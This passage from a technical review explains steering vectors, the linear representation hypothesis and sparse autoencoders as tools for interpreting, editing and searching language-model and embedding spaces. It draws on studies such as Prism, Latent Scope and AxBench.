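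The experiments covered 20 concepts, such as apathy and a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking, in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Each concept had five pairs of contrasting prompts, which were combined with 100 questions to give 500 offsets per layer. A search program then tried 50 combinations of layer and strength, and a language model judged the output. The average cosine between offsets, the c of the averaging formula, was a good guide to which layer to use. When the program searched only the 15 layers with the highest c, it needed 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to reach 95% of the best score it would find. This restriction hardly changed the best score on average, but it made the result noticeably worse for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points out of 100.

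Some concepts remained difficult even with this guidance. To explain why, Robertson and colleagues define *granularity*:

granularity = (average cosine between offsets for the same question) / (average cosine between all offsets).

Suppose the average cosine over all pairs of offsets is 0.2. If the average for offsets from the same question is also 0.2, the granularity is 1, and offsets differ as much within a question as between questions. If the average within a question is 0.6, the granularity is 3. Different prompts then produce similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from one question to the next. Better prompts could reduce the disagreement in the first case. The disagreement in the second case is the context dependence that Carter and Nielsen suspected in fonts.

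Concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower best scores (r = −0.46) and need more trials (r = 0.44). Granularity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in each measure, so a highly granular concept may still score well or need few trials.

These results support part of Braun's explanation and also the objection to it. A poor result at one layer doesn't prove that no vector exists, and anyone who tests only one layer should report that. But when the direction changes from question to question, even the best single vector is a compromise, however long the search. Robertson and colleagues also choose the vector with the best score over a set of questions. Under the stricter definition used here, a vector with a good overall score could still fail on too many individual questions to count as an attribute vector.

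### The linear representation hypothesis and its rivals

The *linear representation hypothesis* underlies this dispute. It is the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in their embedding spaces. Braun distinguishes a weak version, in which this is approximately true for some concepts, from a strong version, in which it is true for all or nearly all of them.

There are good reasons to take the hypothesis seriously. Networks perform many linear operations, which can easily read or change a concept if it corresponds to a direction. Many language models also rescale their activations at every layer, so information in a vector's direction survives better than information in its length. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal that predict a model's behaviour, and adding or removing these directions changes that behaviour. For static word vectors,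 the theories of word analogy also support the hypothesis.

A classifier that detects sentiment along a direction shows only that sentiment correlates with position along that direction. For a single attribute vector to exist, the direction must also be the same in every context, and moving along it must not change other concepts. A slider further requires the attribute to increase steadily with the distance moved.

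The circles for weekdays contradict the strong version. So do experiments Braun cites, in which small recurrent networks distinguished classes by how far a vector extended along an axis, so that the classes formed nested shells, like the layers of an onion. Braun thinks the strong version is almost certainly false for language models but still finds the weak version useful.

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the idea that each concept has a fixed direction. They reject a further assumption in Park and colleagues' formal version, that concepts which can vary independently have directions at right angles under a suitable measure of angle. A space with d dimensions has room for at most d such directions, and a language model probably represents more concepts than that, so their directions probably cannot all be at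 right angles. They could still be close to it. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so many concepts could coexist with little overlap between any two of them.

When concept directions overlap, the offset between two texts' embeddings is not enough to identify which concepts differ. Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). An offset of (0.6, 0.8) may be a full step along the third direction, or a step of 0.6 along the first and 0.8 along the second.

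The cylinder in the hypothesis's name surrounds this offset. Its axis runs from the model's representation of an ordinary output to its representation of an output that expresses the concept. A steering vector averaged over many texts usually deviates from any one text's axis. According to Gao and colleagues, the direction of the deviation matters, because some sectors around the axis bring the concept out sooner while others delay or suppress it. These sectors vary from text to text.

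They tested this with 100 concepts, mainly in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 2 7B Chat. When they gradually removed the part of the steering vector perpendicular to a text's own axis, the output stayed coherent at greater steering strengths, but the concept took longer to appear. Deviating from the ideal displacement can therefore help as well as harm.

They also compared pairs of texts. If similar offsets meant similar responses, two texts with nearly parallel offsets would express the concept at about the same steering strength. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. This fits the hypothesis, but a curved representation or an unreliable measure of when a concept appears could produce the same result. It doesn't contradict Braun's findings, because Braun compared whole behaviours, and agreement may predict how well a vector works on average without predicting which texts it will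 fail on.

In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) replace the constant displacement with a small trained change to the weights of a model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each word draws on the words around it. The change is fixed, but its effect on the activations depends on the context. They trained this change once for each of six models, on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and then applied it to new concepts.

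On AxBench, a benchmark for steering, MetaSteer had a higher combined score than prompting, the best reference method, in all six models. However, five of the six models followed the user's instructions less well with MetaSteer than with prompting, so a flexible method can have side effects too. On a test of personality traits, each method scored higher in three models. These comparisons don't show how much of MetaSteer's gain comes from adapting to context, because MetaSteer was also trained on a large collection of preferences.

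### Five checks for an attribute vector

A user can test a vector without deciding whether any of these hypotheses is true. The checks below go from the simplest to the one that needs the most data.

1. Apply the vector to held-out items, meaning items that played no part in defining it, and count the successes one by one. An average would hide failures like those in Llama 2. The items should include unusual ones as well as close relatives of the examples. Even if the vector works on all of 20 randomly chosen items, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

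2. Compute the vector separately for subgroups, such as serif and sans-serif fonts, and compare the results. As a baseline, split one subgroup at random and compute a vector from each half. If the halves have a cosine of 0.9 and the two subgroups only 0.3, the displacement probably depends on the subgroup. If the halves also have a cosine of 0.3, there are too few examples to tell. In Braun's data, most behaviours needed about 100 pairs before the vector had a cosine above 0.9 with one computed from 500.

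3. Shuffle the labels of the examples, compute a vector from the meaningless groups, rescale it to the length of the real one, and apply it to the held-out items. This shows how often an arbitrary displacement appears to work. Almost any large step might roughen the edges of a letter, for example, and a hasty observer could mistake the result for a bolder font. If the real vector beats all of 19 shuffled ones, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20.

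4. Look for side effects by recording other attributes before and after the change. Savietto and colleagues set a strict standard in a second experiment, with combinations such as "red square". The model had to report the new object, stop reporting the old one, and still report a third object correctly. Centroid vectors met all three conditions in 78% of cases for Qwen and 75% for Gemma, but in only 36% for InternVL, which had done well when the test covered colour alone.

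5. Compare the vector with a non-linear alternative. Carter and Nielsen suggest training a model on pairs of regular and bold fonts to predict the bold version's latent vector from the regular one's. This needs far more examples than a difference of means. Even a purely linear map between 40-dimensional vectors has 1,640 adjustable numbers, and 41 pairs are the minimum needed to determine them. If the flexible model succeeds on held-out fonts where the constant vector fails, the latent space encodes boldness but has no single vector for it. If both fail, the space may not encode the attribute, or the user may need more examples.

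## Directions found automatically by sparse autoencoders

The font tool's sliders and Braun's steering vectors depend on examples that someone chose for an attribute they already had in mind. GANSpace needed no examples, but it used PCA, which can't find more directions than the space has dimensions. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, learns a much larger dictionary, often with tens of thousands of directions, from unlabelled embeddings. The user then searches the dictionary instead of collecting examples.

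### Rebuilding a vector from a few features

Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a *feature*. For an embedding x, the encoder computes a list f with one strength for every feature:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the embedding as a sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The columns of W_d are the directions, and b_e and b_d are learned offsets. Training minimises the average of

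‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

over all the embeddings. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes it expensive to use many features at once.

Suppose a two-dimensional embedding space has four features, both offsets are zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. A text has the embedding (3, 2).

| Feature | Direction | Dot product with (3, 2) | Strength |
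|---|---|---|---|
| nautical | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| question | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| baking | (−1, 0) | −3 | 0 |
| French | (0, −1) | −2 | 0 |

The two active features rebuild the vector exactly: 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2). Four concepts fit into two dimensions because only a few occur in any one text. But a text about baking at sea would be a problem, since equal amounts of "nautical" and "baking" cancel out.

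The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too low. If λ is 0.2, the perfect reconstruction has a loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1. Lowering the strengths to 2.9 and 1.9 adds an error of 0.02 but reduces the penalty to 0.96, so the total loss falls to 0.98. Some newer SAEs avoid this by keeping only the k strongest features, or by penalising the number of active features instead of the sum of their strengths.

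### Prism and its labels

Linus Lee, who writes as thesephist (2024), built Prism at the software company Notion to find out what the directions in a sentence-embedding space stand for. The embeddings come from Contra, a family of models that can also decode embeddings back into text, so users can edit an embedding and read the result. Lee embedded about 31 million sentences and trained SAEs with 8 to 64 times as many features as the embeddings had dimensions. Only the smallest SAEs gave good results, including one with about 8,000 features for a 1,024-dimensional space.

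Lee had GPT-4 name the 8,000 directions, because it would be impractical to search unnamed ones for a direction that makes a sentence sound nautical. For each feature, Lee gave GPT-4 up to 50 of the sentences that activated it most strongly, along with some that didn't activate it, and asked for the most specific attribute that only the first group shared. The labels include "Sweet Treats and Baking" and "Presence of the numbers 12 or 13".

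GPT-4 tended to write labels that would fit almost any sentence. To filter these out, Lee asked it to estimate what share of the activating sentences and what share of the rest fitted the label, then subtracted the second share from the first. If "coherent English sentences" fits 98% of the activating sentences and 95% of the rest, it scores 0.03. A nautical label that fits 92% and 1% scores 0.91.

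Lee acknowledges that using only the strongest examples is a weakness of this procedure. Suppose a feature is strongly active for 50 sentences about sailing and weakly active for 5,000 about travel in general. The label "sailing" gets a high score, but a user who filters a collection by this feature will mostly find other kinds of travel.

One remedy is to draw the examples at random from all the texts that activate the feature, as *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to labelling features. EleutherAI, a research group, estimates that labelling 1.5 million of them in GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with one language model and $8,500 with a better one, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also found the automatic explanations similar to those written by people.

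Labels can also come from people directly. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". A feature predicts a tag for a post if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's words or word fragments. Jørgensen and Hansen score these predictions by *precision* (the share of posts predicted to have the tag that do have it) and *recall* (the share of tagged posts that are predicted to have the tag). Precision helps catch labels that fit only a feature's strongest examples, because it falls when the feature is also active on untagged posts. But this method can only assign labels that the forum's users have thought of.

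### Editing text by changing a feature's strength

Lee demonstrates three ways to edit a passage about research into knowledge and creative work. The simplest is to add a multiple of a feature's direction to the passage's embedding, as the font tool does with an attribute vector. Adding the feature "Nautical terms and situations" this way fills the passage with sailors and vessels but loses much of the original wording.

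The second method encodes the embedding with the SAE, sets the feature to the desired strength α, decodes the result and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Lee expected cleaner edits, since the SAE has learned to separate overlapping features. But the decoder is linear, so everything except the edited feature cancels:

x′ = x + (α − fⱼ)dⱼ,

where fⱼ is the feature's current strength and dⱼ its direction. This is the first method with a step size that depends on the text. A passage that is already nautical moves less, which is useful, but the direction is no cleaner than before.

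The third method, *feature gradients*, does change the direction. Lee's example is two features that often occur together, the US government and economics, whose directions may overlap. Suppose the encoder measures "government" along (1, 0) and "economics" along (0.6, 0.8). Adding 2 × (1, 0) to an embedding at the origin raises "government" to 2 but also "economics" to 1.2. Feature gradients starts from this point and adjusts the embedding in small steps until the encoder's output matches the desired strengths. At (2, −1.5), "government" is still 2 and "economics" is 0.

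In the nautical example, this preserved more of the original sentence structure. The original passage ended with people becoming "clearer thinkers and more prolific dreamers", and the edited version with the crew becoming "better thinkers and more prolific swimmers". After hundreds of edits, Lee's impression was that simple addition works best for broad topics and styles, where related features should change too, and that feature gradients work best for details such as a particular word.

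Features can also be combined. Adding the features for history, baking and the sea produced a sentence about Atlantic shipwrecks and cake decorations. A single direction turned the passage into broken but recognisable French, although the model's training data were mostly English.

Lee regards such edits as suggestive evidence that the directions represent units of meaning and aren't merely correlated with them. But Lee hand-picked the examples and did not count how often edits fail. The edited texts also differ from the original in more than topic. In all three nautical versions, the "I" of the original disappears and "she" or "her" appears. The same happens when Lee adds randomness, so the cause may be the text decoder and not the nautical direction. Decoding the unedited embedding would help to settle this. Researchers could measure how often edits succeed by asking a reader who doesn't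 know which feature Lee changed to choose between five labels for each edited text, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

### Searching a collection with Latent Scope

Latent Scope uses SAE features to find existing texts instead of writing new ones. According to its package description, it clusters texts by a different procedure, although Ren and colleagues say it uses SAE features for this too. The program maps the embeddings with UMAP, groups the points on the map with HDBSCAN (an algorithm that looks for dense regions), and has a language model name each group. UMAP's errors therefore affect the clusters, but they don't affect filtering by SAE feature, because the program computes the features from the full embeddings.

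In Latent Scope 0.6, one search bar lets users look for similar texts, choose a cluster or filter by a feature. In *Tour the Latent Estate*, the developer, enjalot, filters a collection of dad jokes by the feature "cattle and bovine animals". Users can then tag all the filtered rows at once, according to the program's *Explore* guide.

The features come from sparse autoencoders trained with LatentSAE, a library by the same developer. The first training set had 25 million embeddings of educational web text, each covering a chunk of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words). The embeddings have 768 dimensions, and the two dictionaries have 32 and 128 times as many features, or about 25,000 and 100,000. Only 64 features are active for each text (k = 64). The developer suspects that 500-token chunks are too long because they mix many subjects. A dictionary learned from long educational texts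 may also work poorly on short jokes. The developer reports no measurements of how well the filters work.

A notebook called *steering embeddings* shows how features could change a search. It takes the query "a cat and a calculator", adds a feature for cows and rebuilds the embedding. It also builds a vector from just two features, with strengths of 1 and 0.5, and looks up the nearest jokes, so the user can search for a mixture of concepts without writing a query.

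In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to embeddings of more than 420,000 abstracts from computer science and astronomy, and used the features to adjust the meaning of a search query. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) uses SAEs to interpret SimLM, a model that retrieves passages for a query. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the method to vision models and traces its use on word2vec and GloVe vectors back to 2018. Goodfire's *Painting with Concepts* describes SAEs for an image generator that divides a picture into 256 patches. Each patch has its own features, so in principle an edit can be limited to one part of the picture.

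Large dictionaries need search tools. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer because browsing features one at a time makes it hard to discover anything unexpected. Google PAIR shows 16,384 features on a UMAP map, where gaps and distances can be misleading. On Neuronpedia, a website with more than 50 million features and other vectors, users can search the labels or run their own text through a model to see which features it activates most. Running a text is safer when labels are unreliable, and it requires only one example.

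### Comparing and sorting whole collections

Jiang and colleagues use features to describe large sets of texts. They run each text through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and record the highest strength that each of 65,536 features reaches on any token. This gives each text a vector with labeled coordinates, such as "mentions of dogs". They can then compare two collections by counting how many texts in each activate a given feature.

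This method found that the language model Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. A separate language model checked the answers and put the difference at 20 percentage points. Using language models for the entire comparison cost two to eight times as much.

Jiang and colleagues also searched for features that occur together in the 10,000 examples sampled from the training data of the language model Tulu 3. A feature for "hope" in the answers occurred with features for mathematics and lists in the questions, because many answers to mathematics problems contained "I hope it is correct". Tests on new problems showed that Tulu 3 had learned to write the phrase, and it sometimes did so for programming questions too. Nobody would have collected examples of this habit beforehand, which is a good reason to learn the directions first.

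Users can also restrict the vector to the features they care about. Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems using the 500 features whose labels were most similar to "step by step reasoning". The groups differed in how the solutions were written, for example with "first" and "then" or with "so" and "since". With ordinary embeddings, the groups differed in subject, such as money or time, even when the embedding model was instructed to focus on reasoning style.

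As a test of the groups, a language model assigned each solution to one of the three groups using only the groups' descriptions. It chose the original group for 55% to 75% of the solutions in each SAE group, compared with 42% to 98% for groups made with ordinary embeddings. The SAE groups were about the attribute the user had asked for, but their boundaries were often less clear.

SAEs improve on ordinary embeddings most when the user is searching for texts that *have* a property rather than texts *about* it. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned a text that discussed such loops, while the SAE returned one that repeated itself. Searches worked better when Jiang and colleagues had written the feature labels from texts similar to those being searched. Combining the SAE with an ordinary embedding worked better than either alone.

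All these features come from Llama, which is used only to process the texts. To learn what their own search engine's embeddings encode, someone needs an SAE trained on those embeddings, like the ones for Prism and Latent Scope. Relying on another company's SAEs also means accepting that company's limits. Jiang and colleagues used SAEs from the company Goodfire, available through its programming interface, as Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* explains. The interface accepted at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so they analysed only texts shorter than that.

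### One concept in several features

A feature called "female" may not be active for every female name. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes a case in which such a feature stopped responding to "Lily" because the SAE had a separate feature for that name. This effect, called *absorption*, results from the sparsity penalty.

Suppose "female" is the direction (1, 0), everything else about the name Lily is the direction (0, 1), and Lily's embedding is (1, 1). Two features, each with a strength of 1, reconstruct the embedding with a penalty of 2λ. A single Lily feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) and a strength of 1.41 reconstructs it equally well with a penalty of only 1.41λ. The solution with the lower penalty leaves "female" inactive, so a filter that uses that feature would miss every Lily without warning.

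A Matryoshka SAE counters this by computing the training loss several times, each time with a different number of features from the start of the dictionary, so the early features have to rebuild the vector without the later ones. The "female" feature must stay active for Lily because the specific feature isn't always available.

Larger dictionaries also split broad features into narrower ones. In Prism, a small model had a general feature for Christian themes, while the largest had separate ones for Bible verses with and without their numbers. According to *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, features that split from the same parent point in similar directions. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, object that an unstructured list of features scatters related ideas and hides how they are connected.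 They instead filter the features for one subject and link them in a graph.

Users can often work around splitting by selecting several features and adding up their strengths, as Jiang and colleagues do for searches. This works only if the user finds all the relevant features. Also, no single feature can represent an attribute that needs several dimensions, such as the days of the week, which form a circle.

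Another objection is that the dictionary depends on the training run. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2026 paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title states that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. A feature found in one run may therefore not appear in the next, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the embedding lacks the concept.

To see which features are stable, a user can train a second SAE and find the closest direction in it for each feature in the first. In 768 dimensions, a random direction's closest match among 25,000 others would have a cosine of about 0.15, so a match of 0.9 is good evidence that both runs found the same direction. A poor match is harder to interpret, because the second run may have split the feature into several.

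### Learned features against the difference of means

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with attribute vectors on the same concepts. Each test used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. A language model wrote texts that expressed each concept, and Gemma wrote ordinary texts that did not. The difference of means used 144 of these texts per concept. The tests covered two layers in each of two Gemma models.

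The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. For steering, another language model gave each of Gemma's answers three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score 0.

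| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference of means was better than the SAE on both tasks, though not for every concept. Its win rate at steering was 58.7%, counting ties as half a win. Both methods did much worse than asking the model to include the concept.

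Much of the SAE's weakness at detection came from its feature labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the feature that best separated the training texts, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary often contained a good detector with a different label. But finding it this way requires the user to supply examples, which removes the SAE's main convenience. The detection test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

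Detection improved, but steering fell slightly to 0.157. Linear classifiers show an even wider gap between detection and steering, much like the colour classifiers of Savietto and colleagues, so the problem isn't limited to SAEs.

Jørgensen and Hansen reply that AxBench underrates SAEs because it uses poor labels. They used Stack Exchange tags as labels instead, and on several forums SAE features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still worked better. LoRA is a method that trains a small correction to the model's weights. They also filtered the features by how strongly each affected the model's output, but leaving this filter out made little difference. Features chosen only for detecting a tag were surprisingly good at producing it.

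This is good evidence that some features control what they detect, but weaker evidence that SAEs match other methods. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best feature-tag pairs, whereas AxBench tested concepts without selecting those that an SAE handled well. They also took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting did better with the simpler tags, so LoRA and the difference of means might have too. Running all the methods on the same tags would settle whether SAEs match the others.

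They also say that they tuned the steering strength for each feature and that AxBench did not. But Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for every concept and method in AxBench, so tuning probably doesn't explain the higher scores.

The case for the difference of means is strong when the user can already name the attribute. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each synthetic example, so 144 of them cost under a cent. SAEs are more useful when the user doesn't know what to look for. *Position* (2025) recommends them for discovering unknowns, while citing both AxBench and another team's negative results.

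A user can also combine the two methods. In Latent Scope, they could filter a collection by a promising feature, read the results, tag the texts that have the attribute, and compute a difference of means from them. They should also add some examples found in other ways, because the feature may miss some texts that have the attribute, as a "female" feature might miss the name Lily.
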